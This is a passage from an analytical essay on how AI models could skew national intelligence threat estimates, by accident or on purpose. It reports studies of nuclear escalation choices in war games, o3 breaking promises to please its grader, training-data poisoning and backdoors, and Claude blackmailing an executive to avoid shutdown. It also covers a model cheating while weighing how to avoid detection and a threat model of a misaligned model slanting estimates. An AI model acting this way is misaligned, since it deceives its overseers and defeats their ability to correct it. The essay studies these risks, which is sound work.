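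Blaming Russia is not obviously biased, since it has cast many real vetoes and the question required an answer. But the test shows how reasonable guesses can add up to a distorted picture. If Russia had cast 60 percent of all vetoes, it would be the best guess in any single case, and a model that always gave the best guess would blame it 100 percent of the time. A summary of those answers would make Russia look much more obstructive than it was. Analysts of Iraq also began with a reasonable guess based on past behaviour, and they kept it through each new case.

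### Advice is different from assessment

Much of the research on AI and international crises tests what models recommend a country should do, and the results can be the opposite of those from the voting tests. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios and put different countries in the same position. The models generally recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India.

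The models were giving advice, not judging China and Russia to be less threatening, and someone might advise a country to be cautious precisely because it is reckless. But an analyst who asked a model to play the Chinese leadership could easily take its recommendation as a forecast, and these results suggest she might then underestimate the threat.

In August 2026 the same group published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models. It includes about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, most of them about whether to escalate a crisis or build, limit or prevent nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. France scored about the same as Russia, and China came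 just below Britain, so the countries did not divide neatly into the West and the rest.

Jensen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias, with good reason. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, so a model that gave them all the same advice would fail to account for relevant facts. Some countries, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

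The models also answered inconsistently. In the escalation scenarios, when asked the same question five times, they gave five matching answers only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Such random variation could contribute to drift, though it isn't drift itself. If an analyst repeats a question until the answer looks right to her, she will end up with her own view and the impression that the model supports it.

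Three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often with added sentences about the country's survival being at stake and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The increase was 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Team B's organisers framed their question to invite a more alarming answer, and at least some models also respond to that kind of framing.

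### The best forecaster used nuclear weapons most often

A more general reason not to treat a simulated decision as evidence about an assessment is that a decision depends on the player's goals, the available options and the consequences of losing, as well as on what the player expects the rival to do, so two players with the same view of a rival can reasonably make opposite moves.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they had to forecast the opponent's next move before choosing their own. Every move had a hidden score, from minus 95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The use of tactical nuclear weapons started at 450.

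| Model | Average size of forecasting error (points) | Average lean | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too alarmed | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too relaxed | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too alarmed | 79% |

Claude made the most accurate forecasts and had almost no overall lean, yet it crossed the nuclear threshold in the largest share of games. Anyone who judged its assessments by its actions would have wrongly concluded that it overestimated threats. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lesser move that the game's random accidents escalated to the top of the scale.

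The models' forecasts are the part of this experiment most relevant to intelligence. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, while Gemini tended to overestimate them. This comparison is rough because each model faced a different mix of opponents, and any forecaster would score worse against an unpredictable one. No people played, so the scores can't show whether the models forecast better or worse than human analysts would have.

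Some of the worst forecasts underestimated the danger. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents learned to expect that. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated sharply. In one such game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they took the Shah's past restraint as a sign that he had no need to act. GPT-5.2 also made the mistake that Team B called mirror-imaging. When Claude's moves were harsher than its announcements, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although it was deliberate.

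An actual threat assessment would be quite different, because an analyst would give a model a folder of contradictory reports about a real country, some of them false, and ask how strong the country's forces were and what its leaders wanted. Jensen and colleagues say researchers still need to evaluate systems set up for intelligence analysis. Such a system has its own instructions, documents and tools, they note, and may behave differently from the bare models they tested.

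The reason models escalate in these simulations is also unsettled. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggested that they may have learned it from scholarship on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. This was untested at the time. If it is right, a similar imbalance might affect threat estimates, since people write far more about the missile gap than about 1950s estimates that were wrong but caused little concern.

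### Learning what the grader likes

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The grader can be a person but is often another program. It is supposed to reward good work, and as long as it does, a model that aims to do good work will behave the same way as one that aims for a high score.

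Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and made two copies of each, then trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

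The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, a difference of 16 points. Later versions also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The models' behaviour changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

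These versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release, and the tests concerned code and broken promises, so the result doesn't show that a model available to an agency would write estimates to suit its grader. But threat estimates are an unusually bad subject for this kind of training. A grader can check computer code by running it, but it can't wait five years to see how many missiles a rival builds. It has to reward something it can see today, such as clear prose, correct use of "likely" or consistency with last year's estimate. A model trained to score well on those would produce estimates that look sound, but an agency shouldn't reward consistency with last year's estimate if that estimate was wrong.

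Training on human ratings may add a bias towards confidence. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies in which such training made models more helpful but more likely to express unwarranted confidence and less likely to hedge. They suggest that raters may prefer firm, widely applicable answers, and that this could explain the broad summaries. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

The same pressure could continue after training through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An analyst who asks for evidence that the northern depot is expanding has revealed her opinion. If she keeps the drafts she agrees with and rejects the others, and the agency later uses her choices to improve the model, the model will learn her opinion along with her taste in prose. Leaders could indirectly have the same effect by praising some briefings and ignoring others.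 KGB headquarters taught its London station what to report in much this way, although some of the officers in London did not believe their own reports.

The experiments above offer little direct evidence on this point. The nuclear benchmark came closest, because its questions about arms control and acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion. But all of those questions included one, so the benchmark can't show whether the opinion changed the answers. A better test would be to give a model the same reports several times, telling it each time that the reader holds a different view of the rival, and check whether its key judgements change.

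### When a summary comes back as a source

Analysts can also mistake AI-written text for additional evidence. Suppose a model writes the digest line about eight missile transporters and someone files it. A month later, another analyst asks a search tool about the depot. The tool finds the original report, the digest and a briefing based on the digest, and a model writes that three reports mention the transporters. All three rely on one clerk who was repeating a colleague. Something similar happened in the President's Daily Brief, where questions about Iraq led to multiple articles based on the same report, but people had to write each article, which limited their number.

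A second model might not catch the error. In the marking experiment by Kim and colleagues, models gave especially generous marks to other models from the same company, so a checker might be least reliable on text from a model made by its own company. Text written by models can also end up in the training data of later models. Mohamed and colleagues describe earlier research in which repeated training on such text gradually removed the rare parts of the original data. In an archive of estimates, those rare parts would include the dissent footnotes.

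The translation chains show a text losing its meaning as it is passed along, but an intelligence archive differs from them in two important ways. New evidence keeps arriving, which could correct a mistake, or entrench it if a model reads the evidence in light of the earlier summary. The original report also still exists. In the experiment, each model saw only the previous version, just as the analyst in the invented case saw only the digest. A person with several hundred messages to read has little choice but to rely on the digest, but a model can reread the clerk's original words every time it writes about the depot, if someone has set it up to do so and it has clearance to open the file.

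## How a tampered or misaligned model could shift an estimate on purpose

A language model can shift an estimate by accident, but someone could also make it do so deliberately. A foreign intelligence service might corrupt the model or the sources it uses, or an employee or supplier might build in a bias. More speculatively, the model itself might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. None of these is publicly known to have distorted a national estimate, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments and attempts to influence ordinary chatbots.

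### What each of them would gain

A foreign intelligence service might want its own country to look weaker or stronger than it is. A state that is quietly building missiles gains time if its rival's analysts think it has few, while a state with few missiles may prefer to look strong, as Khrushchev did in 1959 when he boasted of mass production. Either might also exaggerate the danger from a third country so that the rival points its satellites there instead.

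Suppliers could have a commercial motive to shift an estimate, as the missile executive Thomas Lanphier did. An employee with strong views about a war might slant a model towards alarm or reassurance, depending on which side they took.

We can only guess how a misaligned model would benefit from shifting an estimate, because that depends on its aims. If it wanted more authority or computing power, overstating a rival's threat might help, because a frightened government may adopt AI faster and check it less. If it mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny, understating the threat would be safer, since leaders have less reason to re-examine good news.

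In most of these cases, shifting the estimate slowly would work better than raising one false alarm. People check a dramatic warning, as a Soviet duty officer did in September 1983. Arsenals take years to plan, so someone trying to influence them has time to shift the estimate slightly in each edition, and an analyst might never see a change large enough to need explaining.

Surprise attack is the main exception, because the attacker needs its victim to stay calm for only a few weeks. Graves (2026) recalls in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Israel had several warnings before the October 1973 war. Its analysts discounted them because they assumed Egypt would not attack without air superiority. A deceiver who knew of such an assumption would only have to reinforce it.

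### Corrupted sources and corrupted models

A foreign service could plant material where the model will read it, without tampering with the model itself, much as services have long planted stories for human analysts to find. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model looks up a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

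Corrupting a model's training text could have a more lasting effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 corrupted documents were enough to teach a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents worked at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of that text. At the 0.1 percent that an earlier study had assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

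Making a model overrate a rival's missile force may take more than the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish on cue. Nothing else in the training text contradicts the gibberish habit, but models are also trained on many ordinary pages about Russia or China, which could contradict a false estimate. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish habit would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, though further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar habit.

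An experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, comes closer to a slanted estimate. They gave a Llama model extra training on articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The change in tone was general and needed no trigger phrase. But the extra training concentrated these articles, and a model that praises a government won't necessarily underestimate its missiles, which state media also boast about.

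Russia may already be trying something similar. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, judges that the people behind Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, almost certainly want to influence models' answers. A public web archive that many developers use for training held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This growth doesn't mean the pages have influenced a model. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get a large Llama model to reproduce any of their content. DFRLab found that such efforts often succeed or fail by chance.

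*LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that Kremlin claims turn up in chatbots' answers because of a shortage of other sources rather than deliberate manipulation. In April 2025 its researchers questioned four chatbots about known false claims, and 21 of the 416 answers supported them. Nearly all the references to Pravda sites came in response to very narrow questions, on which the chatbots could find little else. This should reassure ordinary users, who rarely ask such questions, more than intelligence analysts, who are often asked about subjects with few reliable sources.

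### Insiders and suppliers

An insider can change a model without planting anything on the web. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to social media users. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. The change was so crude that xAI reversed it by the end of the week. A subtler one might have lasted longer, and there is no way to know how many changes have gone unnoticed.

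A developer may slant a model to comply with the law. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. An analyst who used one of these models to summarise reports about China might not notice what it had left out.

American courts have considered how far a government can trust an AI supplier, though the fear in that dispute was that the supplier would enforce its own limits on use, not that it would skew an estimate. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon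 argued that Anthropic could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it felt its limits were being crossed. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not see a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

The courts have disagreed. In August a California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and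 Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The Pentagon feared that Claude would stop working, which its users would notice at once, unlike a slanted summary. But the court's majority made a point that applies to both risks. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber", in the opinion's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Each new version may remove an old slant, but it also gives a supplier or an insider another chance to add one.

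### Five premises about a misaligned model

Graves compares an AI system inside an intelligence agency to Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of British counterintelligence while spying for Moscow. Philby stole secrets, but he also held a post from which he could influence what Britain and the United States believed about the Soviet Union. For a misaligned model to distort an estimate from a similar position, five things would have to be true:

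1. Access: it handles reports or drafts that matter to the estimate.
2. Ability: it can change what a judgement means without making an obvious mistake.
3. Motive: it has an aim that a distorted estimate would serve.
4. Consistency: it pushes in the same direction across many tasks, for months or years.
5. Failure of checks: the people and software reviewing its work don't notice.

The evidence for access is strong. The CIA plans to have AI help draft key judgments, and Graves points out that a model that selects and ranks reports has already limited what an analyst will consider before the analyst starts to think. Still, any one model would probably handle only part of the pipeline, and people or other systems might dilute its slant at later steps or pass it on. Shanahan warns that errors planted by an adversary could spread through connected systems, and a misaligned model's errors could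 presumably spread the same way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model could shift an estimate on purpose. Models already change the meaning of reports by accident, and a capable one could presumably do the same deliberately. Graves also describes how Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity suggested it was considering how to avoid detection. Steering an estimate for years would be much harder, because the model would have to predict how readers would interpret its wording, which even Sherman Kent's board failed to do with the phrase "serious possibility".

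The weakest premise is that a model would have a motive. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic put through similar tests showed some tendency to blackmail. But researchers had engineered these scenarios, and by May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure is less reassuring because recent models often recognise tests, and Graves reports evidence that two other Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than they said so.

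Even if the blackmail was sincere, trying to avoid being switched off that afternoon is very different from having a lasting preference about how Washington sees Beijing. Anthropic's latest explanation is that Claude learned the behaviour from stories about AI systems resisting shutdown. The versions of o3 that learned to side with their grader had a more plausible motive for distorting estimates, but it would lead them to sycophancy rather than a plan of their own.

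A model could slant estimates consistently without remembering a plan. If an agency ran thousands of copies of one model, they would all share any leaning it had. But the leaning would have to be strong enough to show through a good deal of random variation and survive the agency's move to a new version.

### Can a leaning outlive the model?

A leaning might survive in a new model if developers train it on text the old one wrote. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour can also pass from teacher to student this way, according to *Subliminal Learning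 in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, called the effect a fragile by-product of a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. In their tests it disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues also found a large gap when they trained students by both methods on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A student with a very small add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully retrained student. But they reject the idea that the add-on method causes the effect, because full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data.

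The effect is usually much weaker between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) looked at runs in which a student clearly picked up its teacher's favourite animal. In one family of small models, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but under one point when they had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order. A supplier's next version might therefore inherit a leaning if it shared a base model with the old one, while a competitor's model probably wouldn't inherit much.

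A fondness for owls is also very different from a view of a rival's intentions. Another experiment that Feng and colleagues describe is closer, because the teacher favoured a country, the United Kingdom, and wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers. The student model picked up the preference even after researchers had filtered out every answer that seemed to reveal it. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and human readers could often spot them.

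### How the premises combine

Human spies provide some evidence on the last premise, that checks fail. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying on the CIA. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for more than two decades, until a Russian source helped identify him. But these cases are only a rough guide to models, which are in some ways easier to examine. Researchers can copy a model, rerun it and partly read its internal activity.

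As with the Iraqi tanker trucks, confidence should fall with each step in this argument. Suppose a reader gives the steps on access and ability a 90 percent chance each and the other three steps 20 percent each, assuming in each case that the earlier steps hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 0.6 percent. If the other three steps get 50 percent each instead, it is about 10 percent. Published evidence can't settle which figure is closer, though the evidence that exists on motive favours the lower one.

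The lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the argument, because a successful distortion would be hard to detect and an agency that found one would probably keep it secret. But treating that lack as a sign of skilful concealment would repeat Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detection.

### When intent matters

If an agency discovers that its model has been calling the northern missile force "growing" more often than the reports justify, the model may have overgeneralised, absorbed a foreign government's propaganda or followed a dishonest employee's instruction. Its output could be the same in each case. Simpler explanations fit most observed bias, so an accident is the best first guess, and Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent causes.

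An error that consistently favoured one government would be weaker evidence of tampering than an error that appeared only after one odd phrase, which would be hard to explain as an accident. Li and colleagues found that, among English-language state media pages in web archives, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the latest rise came from independent publishers opting out of the archives' crawlers. State media make up only about 0.2 percent of all English pages in the archives, but a model trained on these archives could still lean slightly towards authoritarian governments even if nobody had tampered with it.

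A skewed estimate does the same damage whether or not the model shifted it on purpose, and the agency still has to work out which judgements relied on the model and review them. Graves notes that a company can patch a model but can't recall an intelligence estimate. The appeals court also set intent aside when it considered suppliers, writing that the legal definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts.

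The cause matters more when the agency decides how to stop the distortion. If the bias is accidental, the agency can discuss it openly with the supplier, and it won't change while they work on it. An insider might hide the evidence, so the agency would want to investigate quietly and check whatever else that person had worked on. If a foreign service had planted the material, a new model that read the same sources might make the same error, though the agency could perhaps learn from the error's direction what that service wanted people to believe. If the model is misaligned, training away the visible error might not remove the aim that caused it, and a later model trained on its text might end up with the same aim.

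## Why a small, steady bias is hard to notice

In June 2026 Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal that generative AI affects analysts' thinking before they have a draft to check. In her article, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, she describes a model influencing how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider. Human colleagues do this too, but Pfaff thinks a model can repeatedly influence analysts' reasoning with "consistency, memory, and scale", and so affect how an agency's view develops over time as well as single judgements.

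If Pfaff is right, AI drift could be harder to detect than human drift, because each change would be too small to notice, and more consistent, because one model would make similar changes everywhere. She offers no measurements, and human drift can also be consistent and hard to detect. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces, and most analysts of Iraq's weapons believed what they wrote. Still, people who doubt an estimate often leave evidence of their doubt that a model would not, such as complaints to colleagues or memoirs. Army intelligence wrote footnotes about the missing Soviet missiles, and KGB officers in London told their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

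### How small shifts add up

Suppose the evidence supports a 30 percent chance that the rival is enlarging its northern missile force. An AI system helps with four steps of the analysis and at each one makes the threat look slightly worse. It skips a few reassuring reports, drops a qualification from a summary, suggests expansion as the leading explanation, and picks the stronger of two verbs for the draft.

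Suppose each of the system's four steps adds 0.2 to the log-odds that a claim is true. The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so each step multiplies the odds by about 1.22. Analysts then use the finished estimate as the starting point for the next edition, and the system repeats the same four steps without new evidence.

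| After this step | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% (unlikely) | 49% (roughly even chance) |
| Sorting | 34% (unlikely) | 54% (roughly even chance) |
| Summarising | 39% (unlikely) | 59% (likely) |
| Judging | 44% (unlikely) | 63% (likely) |
| Drafting | 49% (roughly even chance) | 68% (likely) |

Each step moves the estimate by at most about five percentage points, and a reviewer could defend any of them as a matter of style. Yet in two editions the assessment that the force will grow has gone from "unlikely" to "likely".

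People make changes of this size all the time, but not always in the same direction. Suppose eight people handle the eight steps, and each is equally likely to push the estimate up or down by the same 0.2. About 71 percent of the time, the estimate finishes between 22 and 39 percent, which is still "unlikely". It reaches 68 percent only if all eight push upwards, which has a 1 in 256 chance. Real analysts share training, managers and newspapers, so the true chance would be higher.

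The example also assumes that analysts carry the whole shift into the next edition. If they reread the original reports and kept half of the shift each time, the second edition would reach 59 percent, and later ones would rise towards 68 percent without passing it. Rereading the evidence would limit the drift but not remove it.

### Asking for more opinions

An agency might hope to cancel such errors by averaging several judgements. Let s² be the variance of each judge's error, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the average of n judgements is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

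If ten judges' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging their estimates cuts the variance from s² to 0.10s². If r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.64s², about what one and a half independent judges would give, and adding more judges could never bring it below 0.6s². The 0.6 is illustrative, not a measured value for intelligence work, though tests on exam questions have found that models often share wrong answers. A fixed bias is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it, so ten estimates that are all five points too high have an average that is also five points too high.

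Some recent evidence on how consistent models are comes from finance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for one large American fund and the same six questions about the market. The agents disagreed about how trading volume had changed. Those that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of nearly 5 percent. Both measures are defensible, and human researchers disagree for the same sort of reason.

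The agents used a narrower range of methods than people had in an earlier study of similar questions. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58 percent of the human teams had instead worked from relative changes. But the wording of the agents' instructions may have steered them towards a trend.

The choice of measure also varied by model family. 87 percent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one kind of statistic to measure how efficient the market was, and every agent running on Claude Opus chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who ran only the Codex agents would have seen nearly all of them agree about volume and might never have learned that the answer depended on the choice of measure. Gao and Xiao call this risk "invisible sensitivity".

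So the claim about consistency is partly right. Individual runs can differ a lot, but a family of models may keep the same preferences across all of them. A study of trading data can't show whether those preferences would raise a threat estimate, lower it or have no consistent effect on it.

Written reviews from other AI agents also barely changed the spread of the agents' answers. The spread narrowed sharply on some questions after the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, but largely because they copied those reports. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

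### Seven hundred forecasts

An agency could also look for bias by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Suppose a type of event has a 30 percent chance of happening, but a model that slightly overstates threats leads the agency to estimate 35 percent. Out of 700 such forecasts, about 210 events would happen instead of the expected 245. The agency would need about 700 resolved forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error with a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level. At ten forecasts a year, that would take 70 years.

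Larger errors are much easier to find. The agency would need only about 50 forecasts to detect a shift from 30 to 49 percent, the amount that built up in one edition in the first example. But collecting those forecasts would take five years, and the agency would have published several more editions by then.

National estimates contain few forecasts suitable for scoring. Abbot Smith, a CIA estimator, tried to work out the agencies' success rate and found it impossible. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, estimated that those issued since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgements, but he thought most were too easy to be worth scoring, and nobody could check many of the others. If analysts wrote that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and little then happened, they never learned whether he had been. They might also forecast how other countries would react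 to an American policy that Washington never adopted.

Smith also observed that senior readers judge estimates by the two or three that matter most to them. A bias of five percentage points across hundreds of judgements would hardly affect their opinion of the estimates.

Researchers can check financial analysts' forecasts more easily, because companies soon publish the results that the analysts tried to predict. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined analysts' work after they gained access to an AI platform that gave them additional information. The information was still useful, but their work became less accurate, which the study attributed to how they processed the information. A new tool might have the same effect at an intelligence agency, where no regular earnings reports would reveal it.

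### Whether people catch the mistakes

Since so few outcomes are available, agencies rely on people to notice errors as they read, but it isn't clear how well this works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in open-source intelligence, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use. It reports that no one had tested whether analysts caught the AI's errors with even the best-designed set of checkpoints it found.

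The general problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an early large test in a security setting, dating from 2022. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then were offered advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. People's estimated chance of changing their answer after AI advice rose from 20 to 25 percent as their background in AI increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who knew a little about AI seemed to trust it most. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

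In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to future army officers at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

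This is good news for agencies that can train their staff, although the public had answered three years earlier and the study can't show that training made the difference. The cadets paid more attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The rates were almost the same for AI and human advisers.

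Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the larger problem. That figure may be misleading because the study seems to have counted rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, and keeping an answer in those rounds was not a rejection. With five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 236 cadets would have received advice in about 524 rounds in total, and the study counted 516 trials.

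The test measured errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The cadets could also compare each aircraft with a guide, while an analyst judging a rival's intentions has no comparable reference.

### False reassurance

A trial with professional security analysts comes closer to the sorting of intelligence. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. He gave 167 analysts 25 emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group saw neither. Every set of emails included one that the agent had wrongly labeled malicious and one that it had wrongly labeled harmless.

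When the agent wrongly labeled an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group. When it wrongly labeled an email malicious, they also labeled it malicious 54 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. False reassurance misled the analysts much more than false alarms did, even though they earned four points for catching a malicious email and only one for clearing a harmless one.

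The analysts' trust in the agent was partly reasonable. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 percent of the time and its "malicious" verdicts 80 percent. Analysts also found several times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, mostly because the product normally closes the emails it considers harmless, so nobody has to read them. This is a sensible tradeoff for phishing. An intelligence service that sorted reports this way would save a lot of time too, but its analysts would never see the reports set aside by a model that underestimated threats.

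Medical experts are vulnerable too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o recommendations in which researchers had planted errors in three of six cases. They scored 73.3 percent for the quality of their diagnoses, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors who could consult the unaltered recommendations. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to look at the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the trial had no group without AI, it measured how much the planted errors lowered scores but did not test whether the doctors would have done better alone.

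*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up their trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Long experience helped only somewhat. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong, while the least experienced fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Analysts at an intelligence agency could develop the same trust over several years of using a model that is usually right.

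People can fail to correct an AI because they find the same questions hard, not only because they defer to it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. On the 76 that the AI got wrong, people working unaided were right only 19.3 percent of the time. One form of AI help raised this to 24.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If an agency sends its model's least confident judgements to an analyst, she may be no more likely than the model to get them right.

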